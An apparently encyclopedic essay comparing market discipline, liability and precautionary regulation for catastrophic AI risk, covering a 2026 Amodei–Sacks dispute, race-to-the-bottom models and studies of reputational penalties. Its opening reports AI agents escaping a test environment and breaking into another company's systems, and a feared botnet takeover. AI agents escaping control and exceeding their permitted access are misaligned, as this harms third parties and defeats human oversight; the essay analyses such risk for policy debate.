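# Market self-correction versus precautionary regulation of catastrophic technological risk

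## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

Market self-correction and precautionary regulation are two ways of keeping a powerful technology from causing a catastrophe. Under market self-correction, a developer needs no permission to release a product. The developer takes care because otherwise customers may leave, its share price may fall, injured people may sue and insurers may charge more. Precautionary regulation uses public rules to require or forbid something before harm has occurred and before anyone has proven the risk. Governments have used varying mixtures of both for cars, drugs, aircraft and nuclear power. In 2026 the argument turned to advanced AI, and in September a leading developer and an adviser to the US president argued about it publicly.

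### The exchange of September 2026

The background to the dispute was an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, granted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the incident had injured nobody and cost little. But he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disregard for its instructions could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, under a plan that starts with outside evaluators inside each company and ends with agreements between governments. Sam Altman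 of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which also develops AI, backed him.

David Sacks replied the same weekend. Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until March, and he chairs the council that advises the president on science and technology. He told the companies that if they feared superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He opposed the antitrust waiver they wanted from government in return, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also rejected an approval regime, under which a company may not release a product until a public body has tested or cleared it. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier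 Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products.

Sacks accepts some constraints on developers. In an interview with Bloomberg on 14 September, summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called safe products a basic duty of the companies. He also sided with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had written that developers of unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases. He said he would accept narrow standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors were independent of the companies. He had already questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei gave as an example. A month later he allowed that some ideas in a safety bill written by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to frontier companies, those training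 models at or near the highest level of capability. He objected, in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that the bill's threshold, a fixed amount of computation in training, would eventually cover start-ups too.

David Sacks had explained in August why he opposed an agency. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his argument that models would queue for testing as motorists queue at a licensing office, that China would not impose the same wait on its own companies, and that AI is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks also suspects Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear to obtain rules only it could easily meet. Kahn was not persuaded, noting that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they comply with food safety rules, and that China already has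 stricter rules than the United States on identifying AI-generated content. The restaurants show that rules and competition can coexist, but they are a weaker answer to the worry about queues, because a kitchen inspection does not delay the next meal.

The argument about method rests on a disagreement about how large the danger is. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If he is right, the case for prior control is much weaker, regardless of how well lawsuits work. President Trump took a similar position when he met technology executives on 29 September, saying that AI was transforming the economy and that the country must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

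### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to create it. Driving is an everyday example. John Q recounts in *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) that Britain scrapped its speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934 cars killed over 7,000 people. About seven in ten of them were pedestrians or cyclists, and only about one household in ten owned a car. A driver who went through a town at fifty miles an hour got all the benefit of arriving early, while people on foot bore most of the risk.

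Internalising such a cost means making the decision-maker bear it. If the driver expects to pay damages to the people he hits, a higher insurance premium, or a fine, he slows down out of self-interest. The same reasoning applies to software. Talking Points Memo describes the past quarter-century of Big Tech as a history of externalities that nobody properly accounted for. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote in a 2024 book that AI companies want citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities" of their products (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*). In July 2026, Hugging Face was in the pedestrian's position, since it had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how carefully OpenAI ran it. Lawyers and economists call this third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither bought nor used the product.

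### Control before and after the harm

Ex ante control acts before any harm occurs, for example by licensing drivers, setting speed limits or banning dangerous designs. Ex post control acts afterward, mainly by making the injurer pay for the harm. A speeding fine counts as ex ante control even though it follows an offence, because the driver must pay it whether or not he has hit anyone.

Britain already had ex post control in 1934, when 7,000 people died on its roads. Injured pedestrians could sue, and since 1931 the law had required drivers to insure against injuring third parties. In 1935 Parliament introduced a limit of thirty miles an hour in built-up areas, and this time the police enforced it. John Q counts more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year and a fall in road deaths of more than 10 per cent. The speed limit cannot explain the whole fall, since compulsory driving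 tests began in the same year, but those tests were also an ex ante rule.

Ex post control prevents harm through what companies expect to happen if they cause it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Republican senator Josh Hawley doubted that a new AI agency would stay independent of the industry and proposed to "just let people sue you" instead. He said the threat alone would be powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a suit for a hundred billion dollars. Marcus, also a witness that day, replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law leaves gaps. He reprints the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). Both points can be true. The threat of a suit deters a company as long as it expects that somebody will sue, that the court will find against it, and that it will have to pay in proportion to the harm.

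Courts can also step in early, so choosing them over agencies is not quite the same as choosing to wait for the damage. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape, which it says OpenAI discovered only days later.

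### What makes a risk catastrophic

In this dispute, a catastrophic risk is a chance of harm, up to human extinction, that is too large for the party that caused it to repair or pay for. The threshold depends on the injurer's means, so a loss of $5 billion could be catastrophic if a start-up caused it but not if Google did. By this standard, the Hugging Face break-in was not a catastrophe, though Amodei's botnet might be. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and that its revenue was running at about $65 billion a year by August. That valuation would cover a loss of a few hundred billion dollars only on paper, because it rests on a forecast of future profit that investors would revise immediately after a disaster. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

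The problem is worse when harm is irreversible. Every death is irreversible, and courts deal with that by awarding money to the family. But some harms keep spreading after everyone has recognised them. Nobody can recall a pathogen that is passing from person to person, or delete every copy of a dangerous model that anyone could download. Britain let people drive without speed limits for four years, then reintroduced limits because of the deaths. Learning this way works only if a society can still try something else after the first failure.

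A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, a solvent defendant and a working court. Extinction would remove all three, and even a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the defendant. For such harms, the prospect of paying damages deters a developer least when the potential harm is greatest, so any effective restraint has to come before the disaster.

### The main positions

In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel asks three questions that law-and-economics scholars usually ask. The first is whether there is a market failure, meaning that private incentives lead to a bad result for society, that calls for legal intervention. If there is, the second is whether to address it through public regulation, tort liability (the duty to compensate people one has wronged), or a mixture. The third is whether an injurer should pay only when it was careless (negligence) or in every case (strict liability). Different answers lead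 to five positions on AI.

- Markets and existing law suffice. This is close to Sacks's view, apart from his openness to audits, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives it an academic form, sceptical of reflexive calls for new statutes and agencies whenever a new tool appears. Some hold it for the sake of liberty more than safety. The newsletter Stratechery, in a passage Reece (2026) quotes, would "rather roll the dice" than accept a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence.
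- Stronger liability should lead. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, urged European legislators to take liability seriously, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the most suitable tool for many of AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, found the strict version gaining support that October, but warned that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI.
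- Liability and regulation are both needed. Marcus argued this on 17 September 2026, against people who support liability and then treat it as a reason to do without regulation. Aviation has both, he pointed out, and he saw no reason for AI to differ.
- Release should need approval. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, took this view in June 2026.
- Development should pause. An open letter of 2023 asked for a halt to the training of the largest models. Amodei does not belong in this camp, for all his talk of slowing down: in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

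The evidence for the liability position is often indirect. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, points to cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. BMW and Mercedes won German approval for them, then paused the rollout. A court would probably hold the maker responsible for a crash in such a car, and Kessler is convinced that this risk stopped the companies, though they cited costs. If he is right, liability held back a product that a regulator had already approved, which counts in the position's favour. But the example concerns car crashes, whose costs a large manufacturer can pay.

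### Wanting to avoid a disaster and bearing its cost

Much of the dispute confuses two questions: whether developers want to avoid a disaster, and whether they would bear enough of the harm to take sufficient precautions. There is fairly good evidence that they want to avoid one. Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally" and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. His colleague Jakub Pachocki wrote, in a statement reproduced in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the work. Critics replied, as The AI Daily Brief noted,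 that the industry could in theory stop by itself, and Sacks's advice to the companies amounts to the same point.

That reply treats the problem as one of will, but will may not be enough. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to the world is $1 billion, ten times the cost. But if the company that must pay for the measure has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected saving is $50 million, half the cost. Its managers may sincerely fear the disaster and still conclude that the company cannot justify the expense, especially if a rival is about to release a model without the measure.

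Amodei acknowledges a race to the bottom in his own industry, driven by commercial incentives. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf uses this point against him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but emphasizes incentives and the rules that shape them. In a newsletter published the same day, he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

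A greedy company that expected to pay in full for every harm it caused would have as much reason to take care as a scrupulous one, so doubts about a developer's motives do not prove that an agency is necessary. The best thing about the liability position is that nobody has to trust Amodei or Altman. But this argument holds only to the extent that the company expects to pay in full.

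## How much risk a developer accepts, alone and in a race

A developer that does not expect to pay in full will still refuse some risks, and a short calculation shows which ones. Let V be what the developer gains if a project goes well, L what it loses in a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. On average the project is worth (1 − p)V − pL to the developer. That amount is above zero when

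p < V / (V + L)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the probability of catastrophe below which going ahead pays.

### One company and eight billion people

Suppose a company would gain $1 trillion from a powerful AI system and lose $1 trillion, everything its shareholders own, if the system caused a catastrophe. Its threshold, the risk at which it expects to break even, is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent. Suppose society would gain $20 trillion from the system, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. At $1 million a life, the loss is $8,000 trillion and society's threshold is 20/8,020, or about 0.25 per cent. At any risk between these thresholds, the company goes ahead with a project that society has good reason to stop. At 10 per cent, the company expects to gain $0.8 trillion while society expects to lose $782 trillion.

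These numbers are only illustrative, and society's threshold changes considerably with them. If a life is valued at $10 million, it falls to 0.025 per cent, and if the benefits are ten times larger, it rises to 2.4 per cent. The company's threshold doesn't change in either case, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Since it receives a twentieth of the benefits, it would share society's threshold only if it also stood to lose a twentieth of the total loss, or $400 trillion. The legal scholar Kolt names this gap as one of two causes of market failure in AI, along with the pressure to outpace competitors.

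### The developers would die too

Executives have a reason to avoid human extinction even without outside pressure, since they and their families would die in it. The formula can include this by adding the value of their lives to L. If a hundred people run the company and their lives count at $1 million each, like everybody else's, L grows by $100 million and the threshold hardly moves. People usually value their own lives more highly than that. At $10 billion each, L doubles and the threshold drops to 33 per cent. It would drop to 0.25 per cent only if each of the hundred valued his or her life at almost $4 trillion.

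Money is a poor measure here, since many people would refuse a 50 per cent chance of death for any amount of money. It may be better to ask what chance of dying a founder would accept for a success that brought him enormous wealth and power, and perhaps a cure for whatever would otherwise kill him. If the answer is 5 per cent, fear of death has cut the company's threshold by nine-tenths, but the threshold is still twenty times society's. He would match society only if he refused any risk above one in 400, and climbers on the highest Himalayan peaks accept worse odds than that.

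Self-preservation makes developers more careful. But a founder who dies along with everyone else loses only his own life, just as he would in a car crash. The other eight billion deaths are an externality, and he can ignore them however much he wants to live.

### Altruism and optimism

Even slight concern for other people has a larger effect. Suppose the managers weigh other people's gains and losses at a hundredth of the company's own. They then add 1 per cent of $19 trillion to V and 1 per cent of $8,000 trillion to L, and the threshold falls from 50 to about 1.4 per cent. At a weight of one thousandth, it is about 10 per cent. The gap therefore becomes very large only if developers are fairly selfish. However, managers may not be free to act on concern for others when shareholders and lenders want a release.

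Even a conscientious developer compares the threshold with its own estimate of p, and these estimates differ widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of permanently losing control of AI, and the rest thought it less likely.

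This spread matters because any one developer can act without the others' consent. Suppose five developers all refuse risks above 1.4 per cent, the true risk is 5 per cent, and their honest estimates run from 1 to 15 per cent. The four with the higher estimates stop, and the most optimistic goes ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. People who think the danger is great are also less likely to found an AI company, so those who decide tend to have lower estimates of the risk.

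### What a rival changes

So far, a developer that stopped avoided the catastrophe. Suppose instead that if it stops, a rival will build the same system at the same risk with probability q. The developer then faces a chance qp of losing L even though it held back, and its threshold becomes

p < V / (V + (1 − q)L)

For the company with $1 trillion to gain and $1 trillion to lose, the threshold is 50 per cent if the rival is sure to stop too, 91 per cent if the rival has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead, and 100 per cent if the rival is certain to go ahead. In the last case, the company accepts any risk short of certain disaster because stopping would not make disaster any less likely.

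In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs a wide range of mental work at or above human level. They find that once the market has more than a critical number of firms, the firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would reach the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The reasoning also applies to governments. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

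In a race, a developer's wish to be the one that wins raises the level of risk it will accept. A developer that cared only about humanity as a whole would keep society's threshold of 0.25 per cent, provided it thought its rival equally careful. It would value its rival's success as much as its own, so it would have no reason to hurry.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also lower p by being more careful, which slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of that choice.

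1. Each of n teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a number μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

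The number μ sets how much capability matters relative to caution in the race. If μ is large, capability mostly decides the winner, and a team gains little by being less careful. If μ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and the least careful one wins.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), where no team benefits from changing its safety level. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

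Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
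| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many teams. Giving capability more weight or reducing enmity makes the race safer.

Risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a team that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions, while two evenly matched teams take almost none.

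An enmity of 1 is an extreme assumption, because it means a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If extinction is ten times as bad for a team as losing, e is 0.1, and two teams with μ = 1 take full precautions when they know nothing and run a risk of about 10 per cent when they know everything. In this model, a worse catastrophe makes developers more careful, because a team that cuts corners raises the probability of a disaster in which it would suffer too.

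### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of the catastrophe. In his model, which first appeared in December 2025 and which he revised in May 2026, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the Leader and the other is the Follower. They can expect:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
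- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the economic value of the AGI, and π is the probability that it is safe, so 1 − π corresponds to p above. S is the Follower's share of the value, I is the cost of the investment, and D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe.

A player deploys first if it expects more as Leader than as Follower. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving

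V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A player without a rival would ask only whether deployment pays, and D would count:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where each player rushes to deploy a system even though it expects to lose by doing so.

Suppose an AGI costs $0.1 trillion to build, has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and is worth $5 trillion to the Leader if it is. The Follower gains nothing, and a catastrophe would cost each player $100 trillion. The Leader then expects to lose $5.6 trillion and the Follower $10 trillion, so leading is better by $4.4 trillion. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the expected losses rise to $95.6 trillion and $100 trillion, and leading is still better by $4.4 trillion. The result is the same if the cost of the catastrophe includes the players' own lives, which weakens the argument that self-preservation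 will restrain developers.

Since no lawsuit can follow an extinction, Tan proposes that the deployer put up money in advance, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it for deploying unsafely. Only the Leader can lose this deposit, so it does not cancel out. If the deposit is D<sub>private</sub>, the threshold for deploying first becomes

V > (I + (1 − π)D<sub>private</sub>) / ((1 − 2S)π)

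With S = 0, a deposit of 2D ($200 trillion in the example) brings the Leader to the threshold that is best for the two players combined, since together they would lose 2D. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much, but takes the result to show that any deposit raises the threshold somewhat. But just stopping the deployment in the example would take a deposit of $44 trillion.

In that formula, the Leader loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, but as he describes it, the Leader loses the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A certain loss deters far more than a possible one, and $4.4 trillion would then be enough in the example, though that is still more than four times Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. Requiring a certificate also requires a body that tests systems and issues certificates, which makes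 the proposal closer to an approval regime than to the product liability that Sacks prefers.

Posting money in advance is essential only for catastrophic harm. After a smaller disaster, damages would fall on the Leader alone, which would also break the symmetry. Tan shows that sharing the prize, like liability, moves the threshold, and that an equal split removes the incentive to deploy first. The split has to be nearly equal, however. In the example, the Leader would hold back only once the Follower's share reached about 49 per cent of the value.

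The size of the catastrophe, D, matters again if a developer thinks its own system is more or less safe than its rival's. A developer that believes its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 85 per cent sees an extra benefit from going first, equal to 5 per cent of D. With D at $100 trillion, that is $5 trillion, more than it expects from the prize. Tan calls this the saviour premium and sees it in the reasons that Amodei, Altman and Musk have given for building what they warn about. If each of two rivals thinks itself the safer one, at least one is wrong, and the more either fears a catastrophe, the harder it races. A developer that thought its rival safer would have a reason to hold back, but few companies describe themselves as less safe than a rival.

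Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race, because the players would mainly learn from it that D is large. This prediction seems too strong even within his model. The players can also learn from an accident that π is small, and π does not cancel out, because a system that fails is worth nothing to its owner.

The result depends most on the model's assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, each would get zero instead of losing trillions. The result also requires almost all of the prize to go to the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions this, arguing that threats such as cyberattacks by rivals would make a decisive lead hard to build.

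### When rivals hold back

In other models, each developer responds to what its rival does. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms raise the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. When that risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

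If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If each also suspects that the other is the kind that never stops, the outcome depends on trust. With little trust, they race until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, either stopping at once or racing to disaster can be an equilibrium, an outcome that neither firm would leave on its own. An outside rule could then help just by reassuring each firm about the other, even without a penalty large enough to change what a firm would do alone.

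Progress in safety can also favour restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a safety threshold rises at a steady speed for both firms, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm moves beyond it. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The firms then cannot sustain pacing, in which they keep level with safety, if the effective hazard (a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead) is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race regardless of circumstances. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, those cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a shorter wait for safety makes waiting more attractive.

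That safety threshold rises without either firm paying for it. Real safety research costs money, and rivals can use much of it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that these spillovers probably lead to too little exploratory safety research. Safety findings that spread to everyone can therefore calm a race once they exist, but each company has a reason to let others pay for them.

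A clear lead can help too, as it did in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that a team far enough ahead can choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win. Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the two are nearly level, racing dominates unless they fear catastrophe a great deal. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it, so the leader becomes less dangerous but the risk of catastrophe remains. If losing control would be harmful enough, both states pause out of self-interest. This result conflicts with Tan's because in this model a state can reduce the risk by pausing.

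The number of companies matters in most of these models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an example for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent if two companies race through this period, 75 per cent if three do, and 81 per cent if four or five do. Three racing companies take 18 months. Under a common limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6 per cent. Gan assumes the 75 per cent figure, based on a published scenario, so the comparisons are more informative than the probabilities themselves.

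Gan also separates two causes of the companies' speed. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its research adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. If every company counted the danger from its own research in full, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If arriving early no longer helped a company win the prize, it would fall to 12 per cent. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce the racing speed he had assumed, so the exact split is uncertain. But both causes matter in his example, and holding companies responsible for the danger they add addresses only one of them. Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect. When every company must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk falls only to 54 per cent because the companies then race faster.

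Whether one company's caution slows its rivals depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's main case, a small slowdown by one company doesn't change its rivals' speed, but if the prize were smaller, they would respond by speeding up.

Studies disagree on whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, since a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Publishing the research itself has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. Gan calculates that if all companies published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the coordinated pace, although foreign rivals would read the findings too. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*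 (Ding, 2026) examines a company that has found a dangerous capability and can warn others. A rival can also infer from the warning how far the company has got, and may invest sooner as a result, so advanced companies stay silent more often. Voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk when the company's only reason to speak is to prevent a shared accident.

Gan's common limit is the pace a cartel would choose, because it maximises the companies' joint payoff. This complicates Sacks's objection to an antitrust waiver, since the cooperation he fears makes the race safer in the model. But a cartel would still decide in its own interest. Gan leaves out losses beyond the companies' own stakes, and Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. If three companies, each with $1 trillion to gain and $1 trillion to lose, merged, the new company would have no rival to fear, and its threshold would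 be 3/(3 + 3), or 50 per cent.

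## Discipline from customers, investors and reputation

The risk a company accepts depends on what it stands to lose, and customers and investors can impose large losses on it before any court or agency acts. If they reliably punished dangerous products, a developer's losses would be closer to the harm it causes, and the case for outside control would be much weaker.

### Unsafe products do not sell

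When a product injures its users, people stop buying it, warn others, and start to distrust everything else sold under the same name. Investors who expect sales to fall sell their shares the same day, so managers who own shares can immediately lose the value of years of future profit. None of this requires proof of negligence, a new statute, or an official who understands the technology. The company, which knows the product best, has a reason to find the faults before its customers do.

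The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to stay in control of AI mainly because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Organisations also try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone let it make important decisions.

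Their main example is the self-driving car industry, where they believe differences in safety helped cause differences in success. Waymo, known for cautious deployment, had the best safety record and the most success. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and its critics accuse it of testing unfinished software on its customers. The two authors leave open how much Tesla's attitude will hurt it.

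Four companies are a small sample, however, and regulators also influenced the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves attribute much of Cruise's decline to the loss of its licence. The worst accidents also hurt people who were not customers. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one along a street in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise's passengers had no particular reason to leave after that accident, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Sacks has this kind of agency in mind when he warns against a "DMV for AI".

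The two authors think market forces will be enough in many cases and want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They list industries that once raced to the bottom on safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries could push the costs of accidents onto others, and customers and workers found it hard to judge how safe a product or workplace was.

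### Four conditions

Buyers and investors can be expected to discipline a company under four conditions.

1. The person harmed is the customer. A diner who gets food poisoning does not come back. A neighbour kept awake by the restaurant's ventilation has no custom to withdraw.
2. Buyers can see the risk. Hospitals bought a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the clues it had relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
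3. Failures are small and frequent enough to learn from. A plant with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 60 per cent chance of running for fifty years without one. During that time its record is no worse than that of a plant ten times as safe.
4. Buyers can switch. Leaving a careless seller requires a more careful one to go to, at a price the buyer can afford.

Social media is Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a market that did not correct itself. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies' reputations seldom suffer for it. Competition made the problem worse, because TikTok's success pressured its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations.

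### Fraud and pollution

Economists can estimate the cost of a bad reputation from share prices. When news of misconduct breaks, they compare the change in the company's share price with the change they would expect from the movement of the whole market. The difference, called an abnormal return, measures how much value investors think the company has lost. They then subtract fines, damages and clean-up costs from this loss. The remainder is an estimate of lost reputation, the profit that investors expect to disappear because customers, suppliers and lenders will offer the company worse terms.

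For fraud, this remainder is large. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, attributes 66.6 per cent of the fall in value of companies that had misstated their accounts to lost reputation. That loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. Most of the rest of the fall was the correction of a share price that false accounts had inflated. An earlier study by Karpoff and Lott, of companies that defrauded private parties, put the reputational share of the penalty above 90 per cent. In both cases, the company still needed many of the people who had reason to feel cheated, such as investors and customers.

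Pollution usually harms people other than the polluter's customers. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the company's customers get metal of the same quality as before, so they have no direct reason to pay less.

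*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) tested this on a larger sample. The figures here come from a summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova. The sample contains 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with abnormal returns measured over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the report contained an allegation and 1.58 per cent when it announced formal charges.

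But investors seem to have reacted to the expected legal bill. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average cost of compliance or clean-up was $93.6 million. These penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of the companies' market value, while the average loss in share value was only 0.62 per cent. Investors had probably foreseen part of the bill in some cases, especially those that first reached the press when they were settled. When the settlement cases were excluded, lost reputation made up about 20.5 per cent of the fall in share value, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further in cases that ended in larger fines, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

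Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They then applied the method to more recent cases and again found no significant reputational penalty on average, even though companies now say much more about their environmental records. Share prices fell less than in the earlier cases. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value.

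These studies cover mostly ordinary violations, and customers might react very differently to a disaster that killed thousands. The studies also rely on newspaper reports, which favour newsworthy cases and so should, if anything, exaggerate the damage to reputation. When a firm harms third parties, then, its share price falls mainly because investors expect penalties from courts and agencies. The firm's value drops before those penalties are imposed, but if the legal penalties were small, the share price would barely move.

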